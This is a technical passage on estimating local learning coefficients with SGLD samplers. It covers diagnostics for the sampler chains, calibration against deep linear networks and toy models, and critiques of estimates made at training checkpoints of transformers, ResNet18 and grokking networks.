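The trace plots the sampled losses against the step number. It helps to add a horizontal line at the loss of the base point. When a chain started at a minimum is working properly, the trace rises from this line, levels off above it and fluctuates around a constant value. Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and averaging only the losses after that point. In their deep linear network and ResNet18 experiments, they kept the last 10% of each chain. But their pseudocode averages every step from the first, so anyone who copies it has to add the burn-in.

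A trace that is still rising at the end gives an estimate that is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate, and such a slope is easy to miss. Suppose 1,000 directions settle quickly and another 1,000 are so flat that ηP = 0.00001. After 10,000 steps, the last 10% of the chain gives an estimate of about 545, when the correct value is 1,000. Over that last 10%, the trace rises by only 4.5 (in the units of the estimate), while individual samples vary with a standard deviation of about 22, so the trace looks flat. Doubling the chain length raises the estimate by about 40, so running a second, longer chain is a better test than looking at the plot.

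If the step size is too large, the trace spikes, and then the losses become enormous or NaN. Before that happens, the estimate may exceed d/2, half the number of weights, which is the maximum possible learning coefficient.

A loss trace can fall below its starting line because the base point is on a slope, or because the base point is a minimum and a chain has crossed into a different basin. On a slope, the loss starts to fall early and behaves much the same in all the chains. When chains cross into a different basin, the loss stays level for a while and then drops suddenly, at a different step in each chain, and in some chains it never drops. In doubtful cases, the noise-free descent test distinguishes the two, since the loss stays at its starting value if the base point is a minimum and falls if it is on a slope.

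Running several chains gives an error bar for the sampling noise. If λ is 100 and every direction has settled, independent samples have a standard deviation of about 10 around the correct value, so averaging 100 of them gives a standard error of about 1. Agreement between chains doesn't prove the estimate is right, because all the chains start at w* and will give the same low value if they are all too short.

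### Which chains to discard

If some chains diverge at a given step size, the remaining chains are probably close to instability too and give estimates that are too high. Deleting the diverged chains is reasonable, but lowering the step size and rerunning all the chains is safer.

Deleting chains because their estimates are negative causes a worse problem, since it can hide evidence of a slope. Suppose a slope lowers a checkpoint's average estimate to −20, and the chains vary around this average with a standard deviation of 20. About one chain in six gives a positive estimate, and the average of those chains is about 10.5, which is a plausible value. If the true average is 0, the average after filtering is about 16. Running more chains makes the wrong number look more precise.

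Filtering out chains is defensible only if separate evidence shows that w* is a minimum. Even then, researchers should report how many chains they ran, how many they discarded and why, and the estimate from all the non-diverged chains.

### Deep linear networks

The main evidence that the whole procedure works comes from deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million weights. Networks in the largest class had 2 to 40 hidden layers with 500 to 3,000 units each. They also lowered the rank of about half the weight matrices so that the networks varied in degeneracy. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values in all six classes, both at the true weights and at weights reached after 50,000 steps of SGD.

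The number of runs falls from 99 at the smallest size to 54 at the largest, partly because chains diverged and partly because computing resources were limited. Lau and colleagues do not report how many runs were lost to each cause, so some of the agreement at the largest size may reflect which runs were left.

The theoretical value may also be too low for some of the networks. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the global minima, but the sampler starts at one particular minimum. For example, suppose a network has two 2×2 weight matrices A and B, its output is BAx, and the true output is always zero. The formula gives 1.5. At a minimum where B is zero and A is invertible, the loss is quadratic in the four weights of B and flat in the rest, so the local coefficient is 2. Lau and colleagues say they don't expect much difference between the minima of deep linear networks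 but don't know for certain.

The results at the SGD endpoints matter most for this topic because those weights need not be minima, though they were probably very close to minima. The labels contained no noise, so every minibatch gradient shrinks to nearly zero close to the true weights, and SGD has no noise floor. Lau and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum of 0.9, which acts like a learning rate of 0.1 along flat directions. After 50,000 steps, the displacement along a direction of curvature 0.001 shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value. Along a direction of curvature 0.0001, it shrinks by only about 40%, but if it started at 1, the remaining displacement lowers the estimate by only about 1.3.

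Large networks also make the test less sensitive to excess loss, because the excess needed to lower an estimate by 5% grows in proportion to λ. With a million examples, it is 0.07 for λ = 100,000, a thousand times more than for λ = 100. The deep linear tests therefore support the estimator at well-trained endpoints but hardly test it at checkpoints that are not local minima.

The same networks could provide the missing test. Without label noise, the lowest possible loss is zero, so the training loss at any step is the excess loss. If the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, an estimate made after, say, 1,000 training steps should be lower than the value at the nearby minimum by nβ times the training loss.

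The lack of noise also makes sampling easier, because the minibatch gradients vary little near the true weights. Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with full-batch MALA on a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two samplers agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, but the labels again contained no noise, so the comparison can't show how much minibatch noise would inflate an estimate on real data.

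### The toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* tests the estimator on a network small enough to analyse by hand, at critical points with quite different losses. The network compresses six input features into two hidden numbers and reconstructs the features from them. Each feature has a weight vector in the plane, and at the critical points these vectors form regular polygons. When they form a pentagon, for example, the network represents five features and ignores the sixth.

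The paper gives exact learning coefficients for three of the critical points. A plain pentagon has λ = 7. A hexagon has λ = 8.5, because representing the sixth feature fixes three more weights, and each fixed weight adds 1/2. A pentagon with a positive bias on the sixth feature also has λ = 8.5.

| Critical point | Exact λ | Estimate | Standard deviation between chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
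| Pentagon with a positive bias | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are 6% to 17% too high. With only 5,000 examples in the chains, the choice of examples alone can shift an estimate by about 0.6 or 0.7, so the errors are not alarming.

The paper concludes that the estimates put the critical points in the order that theory predicts. This is correct, but the exact values provide only one difference to test it, between 7 and 8.5. The estimates separate the two points with equal coefficients by almost as much as they separate the plain pentagon from the hexagon. The other fifteen critical points are versions of a square, with estimates between 0 and 6.2, and the paper gives no exact coefficients for squares with six features.

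Chains at the squares with higher loss tended to drop to a polygon with lower loss. To prevent this, the paper used a separate step size for each group of critical points, small enough that in most of the ten chains no more than 5% of samples had a loss below the critical point's. The step sizes ranged from 0.0000005 for the points with the highest loss to 0.00005 for those with the lowest, and every chain ran for 10,000 steps.

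At the smallest step size, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.34 to reach 63% of its full contribution, while at the largest it needs only about 0.003. The chains at the high-loss points had much less time to spread out, which lowers their estimates, so part of the increase in λ̂ from the squares to the hexagon may come from the step sizes. A fairer comparison would use more steps wherever the step size is smaller, as the paper suggests, although a longer chain also has more time to escape.

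The 5% rule works best with full-dataset losses. For λ = 7 and 5,000 examples, the sampled losses average only about 0.012 above the minimum. If minibatch losses vary by more than about 0.007, more than 5% of the samples in a healthy chain will appear to fall below the minimum.

### Other samplers, and doubts about convergence

Standard SGLD uses the same step size for every weight, so stiff directions limit the step size and flat directions then need very long chains. *From Global to Local*, by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, compares SGLD with four alternatives on deep linear networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights, using data with noisy labels. Two of these, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, divide each weight's step size by the recent size of its gradients. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum. Every chain started at the true weights and ran for 50,000 steps, and only the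 last 10% of steps were kept.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did best. Their estimates were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks, although the advantage was less clear for the smallest networks. Standard SGLD also had an average error of zero at some step size, but many of its runs diverged there. Two errors probably cancelled, since the chains were too short for the flat directions and too unstable in the stiff ones. A zero average error at one step size is therefore weak evidence that a sampler works, and an estimate that stays the same over a range of step sizes is better evidence.

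The paper prefers RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD because RMSPropSGLD's failures are easier to see. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to far more than d/2 and its loss trace shows large spikes, while AdamSGLD's estimates get worse gradually and its traces look normal. On a four-layer language model whose learning coefficient is unknown, RMSPropSGLD also gave more consistent estimates across step sizes than SGLD.

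The adaptive samplers have a small theoretical flaw. They divide each weight's step by a number that they keep updating as the chain moves, so exact sampling would need a correction term that the paper's pseudocode leaves out. If the number were fixed, dividing by it wouldn't change the distribution, provided the variance of the noise was divided by the same number.

Many researchers care more about the order of coefficients than their exact values, so the paper also measures how often a sampler ranks two networks correctly. The adaptive samplers again do better, and they get the order right at smaller step sizes than they need for accurate values. However, the coefficients of two checkpoints from the same training run usually differ by much less than those of the random networks in this test can.

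The benchmark's formula subtracts the loss of the first minibatch, but the loss on the full dataset would be better. If minibatch losses vary by 0.01, using the first one can shift an estimate by about 724 with a million examples. Computing the full-dataset loss takes one pass through the data and removes that error.

Hitchcock and Hoogland question SGLD's convergence proofs because the proofs usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when the network has two or more layers. Earlier results show that, in theory, the full-batch version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows this fast.

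For L = w⁴, each step multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw², apart from the noise and the pull. Once w² exceeds 1/(ηnβ), each jump overshoots the minimum and lands farther out than the last. With η = 10⁻⁶ and a million examples, this happens beyond |w| = 3.7. The samples around the minimum have a standard deviation of about 0.035, so a chain of practical length has no realistic chance of getting that far. It can sample the neighbourhood well for millions of steps even though it would diverge if it ran forever. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open how to turn this kind of local success into a theorem, and in particular what determines the region that a chain effectively explores.

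### Exact values for small models

Exact local coefficients are now much easier to obtain when the loss is a polynomial in two weights. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an algorithm that computes them for any such loss in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, and they offer the results as ground truth for calibrating samplers.

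The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which is the smallest convex region containing the point (a, b) for each term x^a·y^b in the loss and everything above and to the right of those points. The diagonal line a = b enters the region at some point (δ, δ), and in simple cases λ = 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and meets the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = 3/4. Adding 1/2 for the squared weight and 1/4 for the fourth power gives the same value.

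The shortcut can fail if the coordinates are badly chosen. The loss (y − x)² has the same polygon as x² + y², so the shortcut gives λ = 1. But the loss is zero along the whole line y = x, and the correct value is 1/2. Replacing y by y + x turns the loss into y², and the polygon then gives the right answer. Earlier methods for finding such a change of coordinates could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify those cases, treat them separately and prove a limit on the number of steps.

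The two-weight test can be scaled up because learning coefficients add when losses on separate weights add. A thousand independent copies of x² + y⁴ give a loss with 2,000 weights, both stiff and degenerate directions, and λ = 750. If the base point is then moved from the minimum to a known point, its excess loss is known exactly, and the estimate under a weak pull should be 750 minus nβ times that excess. A sampler that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a real checkpoint.

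For ordinary three-layer networks, the bounds in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* offer a one-sided check. If an estimate at a well-trained minimum is far above the bound, the sampler settings are the first suspect, but an estimate below the bound may still be wrong.

### Drift towards more degenerate weights

Even a well-tuned chain at an exact minimum can end up measuring a different point, because the noise pushes it towards places where the weights can vary more. This can happen with the earlier loss L = w₁²·w₂⁴, a million examples, β = 1/log n and a base point of (0, 1), where λ is 1/2. The loss is zero everywhere along the line w₁ = 0. When w₂ is smaller, w₁ can vary more for the same increase in loss, so more of the posterior lies near that part of the line. Integrated over w₁, the density along the line is roughly proportional to 1/w₂²,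 multiplied by a factor from the pull towards the base point.

At γ = 1, the pull is too weak to prevent the drift. Most of the localised posterior lies near w₂ = 0, where λ is 1/4, so a chain that samples the posterior fully gives an estimate of about 0.25. At γ = 100, the samples stay near the base point and the estimate is about 0.50.

With a step size of 10⁻⁶, a chain needs about a million steps to drift a distance of 1 along the line, and several million to settle. A chain of 50,000 steps stays near the base point and returns that point's coefficient, about 0.50, even at γ = 1, so a longer chain is not always better. The chain has to be long enough for the loss to level off but too short to travel far along the valley. Recording its distance from w* shows whether it has gone too far.

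A slow fall in the trace after it levels off can be a sign of this drift. Noise-free descent doesn't move in that case, because the drift comes entirely from the noise.

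## Estimates at early checkpoints and through training

Most LLC estimates away from a minimum are made in series, at checkpoints saved during training. Researchers run the sampler at each checkpoint, plot λ̂ against the training step, and interpret rises and falls as changes in the network's complexity. One advantage over a single estimate is that an error of the same size at every checkpoint doesn't change the shape of the curve. But the effect of the loss slope varies between checkpoints, because the excess loss and the gradient norm change a great deal during training. The curvature also changes, which affects how accurately a given chain samples.

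### Fixed or retuned settings

Lau and colleagues fixed the sampler settings for ResNet18. For each set of experiments they did one calibration run, then used the same step size, chain length, batch size and γ at every checkpoint of every training run, so that the estimates would be comparable. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tuned their settings on final checkpoints and then tried them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier. (This is the same transformer study, under a slightly different title, whose settings of γ = 300 and γ = nβ came up above.)

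With fixed settings, the estimated curve can follow the curvature instead of the LLC. For example, if the curvature of 100 directions rises from 10 to 100 during training, these directions still contribute 50 to λ throughout. With the settings of Hoogland and colleagues' language model (step size 0.001, nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), the estimate is about 37 at the start, because the pull toward the checkpoint reduces each direction's contribution. At the end it is about 111, because the step size is too large for the higher curvature and the samples spread too far.

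Retuning the sampler at each checkpoint avoids unstable chains but can change what the estimate measures. With the ResNet18 settings, halving the step size while keeping 3,000 steps cuts the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.1 from about 0.12 to 0.065. With nβ = 21.7, raising γ from 100 to 200 lowers the contribution of a direction with curvature 5 from 0.26 to 0.18. If a researcher makes either change partway through a series of checkpoints, that change alone makes the curve drop at that point.

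The best compromise is probably to keep nβ and γ fixed across checkpoints, because they determine what the estimate measures, and to choose the step size at the sharpest checkpoint rather than the last one. If the step size has to vary, the number of steps should vary inversely with it.

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so that the chains at every checkpoint used the same batches and noise. This smoothed the curve, mostly late in training, without changing its overall shape. Neighbouring estimates then share much of their sampling error, so a smooth curve is not evidence that they are accurate. Repeating the series with a different seed gives a better sense of the noise.

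### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention on part of the Pile. They also trained a model with about 50,000 weights to solve linear regression problems. Each of its inputs is a list of example pairs (x, y) that follow a randomly chosen linear rule, plus noise, and the model has to predict the next y. Inferring the rule from these examples is a simple form of in-context learning.

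They smoothed the LLC curve, differentiated it with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and used the plateaus, where the slope is close to zero, to divide training into stages. They then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Model | Steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learns to predict each token from the one before it |
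| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads start to look at the previous token |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression model | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
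| Regression model | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression model | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |

An attention head is a part of a transformer that picks out earlier tokens and copies information from them. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in either model after the last stage in the table.

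Some of the matches are close. The language model's predictions were nearest to the statistics of token pairs at around step 900, where the first stage ends, and were then only 0.3 nats above the lowest loss that such statistics allow. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after they had drawn the stages, and they acknowledge that the positions of the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a plateau. The matches are therefore weaker evidence than if they had been predicted in advance.

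Hoogland and colleagues say that the LLC is defined only at local minima and that their checkpoints typically aren't minima, but they give three reasons to trust the estimates anyway. Their own estimates were stable throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough, Lau and colleagues recovered the correct coefficient at weights found by SGD, and estimates for the toy model of superposition were sensible away from minima.

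The results at SGD weights cover only the ends of well-trained runs, and the toy model results depended on step sizes chosen to stop chains from escaping downhill. The stability of the estimates is the weakest reason to trust them, because a strong pull toward the checkpoint makes them stable at any checkpoint.

Hoogland and colleagues are surprised that the procedure works at all far from a minimum, and they leave the explanation open. They suggest that the estimate might be the LLC of a different loss function that has a critical point at the current weights. Chen and Murfet's later account, in which a low nβ hides the weaker patterns in the data, is one way to make that idea precise.

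### Could the curve repeat the training loss?

The quadratic formula limits how much the slope can matter. If no direction curves downwards, the slope lowers the estimate by at most

(nβ)²·|g|²/γ

where g is the gradient on the sampler's full dataset. The bound needs only the gradient norm, which is cheap to compute at every checkpoint. The table shows the largest possible reduction for a gradient norm of 1. It grows with the square of the norm. The single-head estimates are from Wang and colleagues.

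| Series | nβ | γ | Largest reduction at gradient norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 or 200 | 4.7 or 2.4 |
| Regression model | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Single attention heads | 30 | 200 | 4.5 |
| ResNet18 | 4,621 | 1 | 6,400 |

The ResNet18 figure is lower than the value from the formula because a chain of 3,000 steps is too short to finish descending. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues give γ = 100 in their text and γ = 200 in their table of settings. Their printed update rule halves γ twice, which may explain the difference.

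The slope barely affects the language model's LLC estimates when the gradient norm is 1, but it can lower them by up to 42 when the norm is 3. Plotting the full-data gradient norm next to the LLC curve would therefore show how much of the curve could be due to the slope.

As training reduces the excess loss, the slope term usually shrinks and the LLC estimate rises. A rise in the LLC curve may therefore partly reflect the falling loss. In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC curve adds little information there.

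A falling estimate is harder to explain in this way. The regression model's estimate fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000 while its performance on typical inputs kept improving. Over the same period, many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero, which makes the outputs insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, and the vanishing weights are a plausible source of real degeneracy. The gradient norm still needs checking because it can rise while the loss falls, but this decline is the best evidence in the study that the estimate reflects more than the loss.

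Curvature statistics support this conclusion. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue fell with the estimate after step 40,000, but from about step 120,000 they rose again while the estimate kept falling. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

The language model's estimate fell only between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and this dip is less certain. When Wang and colleagues studied the same training run with nβ raised to 30 (they give the earlier value as 23), the dip flattened out on several kinds of text and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on others. They think the new sampler settings more likely caused these changes than the choice of text. They also trained three more models in the same way, and the dip did not appear in some runs.

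A shrinking slope term could produce this pattern. In an invented example, the part of the estimate that comes from curvature falls by 5 during the dip while the slope term shrinks from −12 to −8, so the plotted dip is only 1. Under a strong pull, raising nβ from 21.7 to 30 multiplies the curvature part by 1.38 and the slope term by 1.91. The curvature part then falls by 6.9 and the slope term shrinks by 7.6, so the dip becomes a small rise. A modest change of settings could therefore remove a stage even if the network has not changed.

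Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds and found the same sequence of stages each time, except that three of the five language models showed two extra stages late in training. The stages are therefore not accidents of a single run, but the loss could still be driving the curve of estimates, because it also follows much the same path in every run.

A problem specific to transformers is that their training loss averages over overlapping pieces of each text, so it isn't the log-likelihood of independent examples that the theory requires. In a test on the regression model, a proper likelihood gave the same ordering of checkpoints and nearly the same estimates, except at the final checkpoint.

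### Single attention heads

Wang and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each of the language model's 16 attention heads by sampling only that head's weights and keeping all other weights fixed. They used four chains of 200 steps with no burn-in.

The curves of different heads were similar early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by their curves alone, and the groups matched a classification based on the heads' behaviour. The induction heads ended with lower estimates than the heads that memorise common token sequences. Among the memorising heads in the second layer, those with higher estimates had memorised more sequences.

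The slope of the loss is less likely to distort comparisons between heads than comparisons between checkpoints. All the heads at one checkpoint share the same loss, so the overall loss can't explain why one head's estimate is higher than another's. The gradient with respect to each head's weights can still differ, and the bound above applies to that part of the gradient alone.

The differences between heads may still be mostly differences in curvature. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction needs a curvature of about 6.7 to contribute half its full amount, so for flatter directions the estimate is close to a sum of curvatures. Wang and colleagues report that, at the end of training, the estimates rank the heads in nearly the same order as two simpler measures, the Hessian trace and the rise in loss when a head's output is replaced by its output on a different text.

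The Hessian trace and the LLC estimate disagreed for the whole model. The trace showed the boundaries at about 900 and 8,500 steps but missed the one at 6,500. After step 17,000, the trace kept rising while the LLC estimate mostly levelled off. Wang and colleagues point out that the trace uses second derivatives at one point and the LLC estimator uses first derivatives at many points, so the two are unlikely to have the same errors. They judge that the LLC gives the clearer picture of this model, although the trace needs less tuning. Their estimates of the Hessian's rank were inconclusive because they depended heavily on the chosen threshold.

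Wang and colleagues also estimated learning coefficients on computer code. The induction heads had higher estimates than the memorising heads, and one induction head had a much higher estimate than the other, although the two were almost equal on ordinary text. When the researchers switched off each induction head in turn, the one with the higher estimate on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters, which fits the difference in estimates.

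Changing the data creates a slope even at an exact minimum. Suppose code makes up 10% of the training data and the gradient over all the data is zero. If the gradient on the code alone has norm 0.9, the gradient on the rest must have norm 0.1 and point the opposite way, so the checkpoint is a minimum for the mixture but not for either part. With the settings above, the slope could lower the estimate by up to 3.6 on code and up to 0.05 on the rest.

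The problem is larger when the reference data come from another model. To measure how much each head knows about simple sequences, Wang and colleagues replaced the task loss with the distance between the network's predictions and those of a smaller, one-layer transformer. Around step 6,500, the estimates for all the heads began to fall relative to the ordinary ones, which use the task loss. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a relative loss of information about simple sequences.

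But the two-layer model also starts to diverge from the one-layer model at about that point. It is then moving uphill on the new loss, and the growing slope lowers the estimates whether or not the heads lose information. Comparing the two layers gives safer evidence of lost information, because both had the same reference model. Late in training, the estimates for the memorising heads fell much further in the first layer than in the second.

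### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five learning rates, seven batch sizes and ten values of momentum, changing one at a time. They repeated each run with five random seeds and estimated the LLC every 1,000 or 2,500 steps. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, although training loss reached roughly zero in most runs. Repeating the learning rate and batch size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave very similar results.

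The early parts of these curves depend strongly on the slope of the loss. Without noise, the sampler's 3,000 steps would move the weights about as far as 7 training steps at a learning rate of 0.2, or 277 at 0.005. If the loss would fall by 0.05 over those training steps, the estimate drops by about 230. After the first 1,000 training steps, the sampler's descent equals less than 1% of the training so far at the highest learning rate and more than a quarter of it at the lowest, so runs with low learning rates are likely to have larger errors.

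The slope matters much less at the end of training, because a training loss near zero leaves little to descend. But the estimate can still follow the training loss after the loss appears to have reached zero. When a classifier fits its training set confidently, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss. For example, training losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 both look like zero on an ordinary plot, but a direction with a curvature of 0.1 in the first network might have a curvature of about 0.001 in the second. Its contribution to the estimate would then fall from 0.12 to about 0.001.

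This matters for the learning rate experiment because all the runs had the same number of steps. The product of learning rate and steps is therefore 40 times as large for a run at 0.2 as for a run at 0.005. Higher momentum has a similar effect. Some of the lower estimates in these two experiments may simply reflect effectively longer training. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints with equal training loss.

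The batch size experiment avoids this confound because every run had the same learning rate and number of steps. Smaller batches do leave SGD with a higher noise floor, which lowers the estimate, consistent with what Lau and colleagues report. But that explanation is weaker where the training loss is close to zero, because the minibatch gradients are also small there. So the final batch size results are the best evidence that SGD noise lowers the estimate for some reason other than the slope.

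### Natural gradient descent

In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) compared natural gradient descent (NGD) with SGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so it takes longer steps in flat directions and shorter steps in steep ones. Saghir and colleagues add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal to keep the inverse stable. The larger this constant is, the more NGD behaves like SGD.

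NGD gave higher LLC estimates than SGD over a range of network sizes, and a higher Hessian trace. More smoothing lowered NGD's estimates towards those of SGD. The LLC estimates levelled off during training while the Hessian trace continued to fall, so the two did not measure the same property.

In their most informative experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until the loss and the learning coefficient estimate were stable, then made two copies and continued one with SGD and the other with NGD. The estimate usually rose after the switch to NGD, and it rose faster and higher at larger NGD learning rates. With SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly.

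Faster convergence could produce the same result, because a network closer to a minimum has a smaller slope term and a higher estimate. One of their controls suggests that the checkpoint was some way from a minimum. When they raised SGD's learning rate a hundredfold after the split, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the training and validation losses dropped sharply. The same control also counts against the slope as the explanation. If the slope had made the earlier estimates much too low, the SGD estimate should have risen as the loss fell, but it did not.

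Saghir and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies only to models that have converged. They also misprint the usual inverse temperature in their settings as log n instead of 1/log n. This matters to anyone repeating their experiment, because the two values differ by a factor of 121 for MNIST's 60,000 training images.

### Modular addition and grokking

In modular addition, a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. Small networks often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule much later. This delayed improvement on held-out data is called grokking. It is a useful test for learning coefficient estimates made through training, because held-out performance changes while the training loss stays low.

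The 2023 hackathon project that sampled only across the slope also estimated the coefficient of fully trained modular addition networks. The estimates grew almost exactly linearly with the prime modulus p and were within a factor of two of the theoretical value for an idealised network. They hardly depended on how many circuits, or separate copies of the solution, a network had learned. For the largest prime, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other.

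The project also trained networks on random operations, which they could only memorise. The estimates for these networks grew roughly with the square of the table size, and for tables of up to 25 numbers they nearly equalled the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. Agreement with theory was worse for larger problems, where the networks had not converged as well. These endpoint results give some reason to expect the estimate to fall when a network moves from memorising to the general rule.

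The participants tested this on addition modulo 53 by estimating the coefficient at 25 checkpoints, 60 training batches apart. The sampler used only the training data, but the estimates closely followed the held-out loss, and a second run gave a similar result. A change in excess loss is unlikely to explain the match, because the training loss was nearly stable when the held-out loss fell, and sampling across the slope removes most of the slope term in a simple basin. But the training loss may still have been shrinking on a logarithmic scale, along with the curvature, as in the ResNet18 runs.

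Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give exact coefficients for a similar problem. Their network has one hidden layer of K neurons, and each neuron squares its input. With 2p inputs and p outputs, each neuron has 3p weights. Doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four doesn't change its output, so each neuron has one direction that has no effect. The coefficient at a typical exact solution is therefore half of the remaining number of directions:

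λ = K·(3p − 1)/2

as long as K isn't too large. For p = 53 and K = 100, λ is 7,900, only slightly below the regular value of 7,950. A solution that uses only 20 distinct neurons would have λ = 1,580 under similar conditions. The formula is linear in p, like the hackathon estimates. It also suggests why those estimates grew much more slowly than the networks, since a trained network may use only some of its neurons.

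Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a higher learning coefficient to a generalising basin with a lower one. They report that estimates made on the training data track the start of generalisation and vary with the severity of grokking. They also point out that the theory describes which basin a Bayesian learner prefers as the amount of data grows, whereas grokking happens during training on a fixed dataset, so the coefficient alone can't predict when a network will switch basins.

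The memorising network is near a minimum of the training loss but far from a minimum of the population loss, so its estimate describes only the training loss. After the switch, the network may be near a minimum of both. The estimates before and after the switch therefore have different meanings, although a falling curve may still be a useful signal.

The scale of the weights may also confound estimates during grokking. In a network with quadratic activations, if a neuron's input weights double and its output weights fall to a quarter, the curvature along the output weights rises sixteenfold and the curvature along the input weights falls fourfold. The network's outputs and the learning coefficient λ are unchanged, but an estimate at a fixed localization strength γ can change. Other researchers have linked grokking to changes in the weight norm, so the norm should be plotted alongside the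 estimate.

### Controls for a series

The most direct control is to run the noise-free descent test at each checkpoint and add the measured slope term back to λ̂ to get a corrected curve. The test takes one chain per checkpoint, compared with the 20 that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model. If a stage boundary moves or disappears in the corrected curve, it depends on the slope.

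Changing nβ gives an independent check. Under a weak pull, the estimate falls linearly as nβ rises, provided the directions that matter are well curved. For example, if a checkpoint gives 450 at nβ = 1,000 and 350 at nβ = 3,000, extending the line back to nβ = 0 gives λ ≈ 500, and its slope gives an excess loss of 0.05.

When γ pulls the sampler strongly toward the checkpoint, the curvature part of the estimate is proportional to nβ and the slope term is proportional to (nβ)². For example, if γ is held at 200 and the estimates are 40 at nβ = 20 and 60 at nβ = 40, then at nβ = 20 the curvature part is 50 and the slope term is −10. An estimate at a third value of nβ can be used to check whether these two scalings hold.

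Once the pull toward the checkpoint dominates, raising γ from 200 to 2,000 divides the whole curve by about ten without changing its shape. Curves at several large values of γ will therefore have the same shape, so comparing them is not a useful test. A useful test requires a lower γ, at which the chains can actually move. These chains may escape from some checkpoints, which is a sign that those checkpoints are not minima.

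Own-output loss has no slope at any checkpoint, so if a rise or fall appears in both the own-output series and the ordinary one, the slope of the task loss didn't cause it. A feature that appears only in the ordinary series may come from that slope, or it may be a real property of the task that own-output loss can't detect. One of the other controls is needed to tell which.

The Hessian trace takes so little compute that it can be estimated at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues used 100 examples and 50 random vectors. If the trace and the learning coefficient estimate follow the same curve throughout training, the sampler has probably added no information beyond the trace. The largest eigenvalue, computed on a large sample, is also worth recording to check whether the step size was safe at each checkpoint.

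Repeating the sampler at the same checkpoints measures sampling noise. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the standard deviation between repeated estimates averaged only 4.2 over training, although individual chains varied much more. Repeating the training shows whether the curve is specific to one run.

Neither kind of repetition separates the estimate from the loss, since both follow the same path each time. Separating them requires training runs that differ in learning rate, batch size or regularisation, so that some checkpoints have equal loss and gradient norm but different histories. If the estimates at these checkpoints differ by more than the sampling noise, neither the loss nor the gradient norm can explain the difference.

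## What the estimate still measures

Three theorems give the learning coefficient its meaning at a local minimum: the free energy formula, the proof that λ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and the formula for Bayesian generalisation. None of them applies at a checkpoint where the loss gradient is nonzero. The estimator still returns a number there, but researchers disagree about what that number measures.

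### What the theorems lose on a slope

The free energy formula compares regions of weight space. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses it to write the posterior odds between two minima. If both fit the data equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ are roughly n to the power of the difference in λ. With a million examples and a difference of 10, that is about 10⁶⁰ to 1. The comparison fails on a slope, where, as calculated earlier, the free energy depends on the radius of the ball.

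Part of the formula survives in a different form. At β = 1/log n, rearranging the estimator gives

n·L_n(w*) + λ̂·log n = n·E[L_n]

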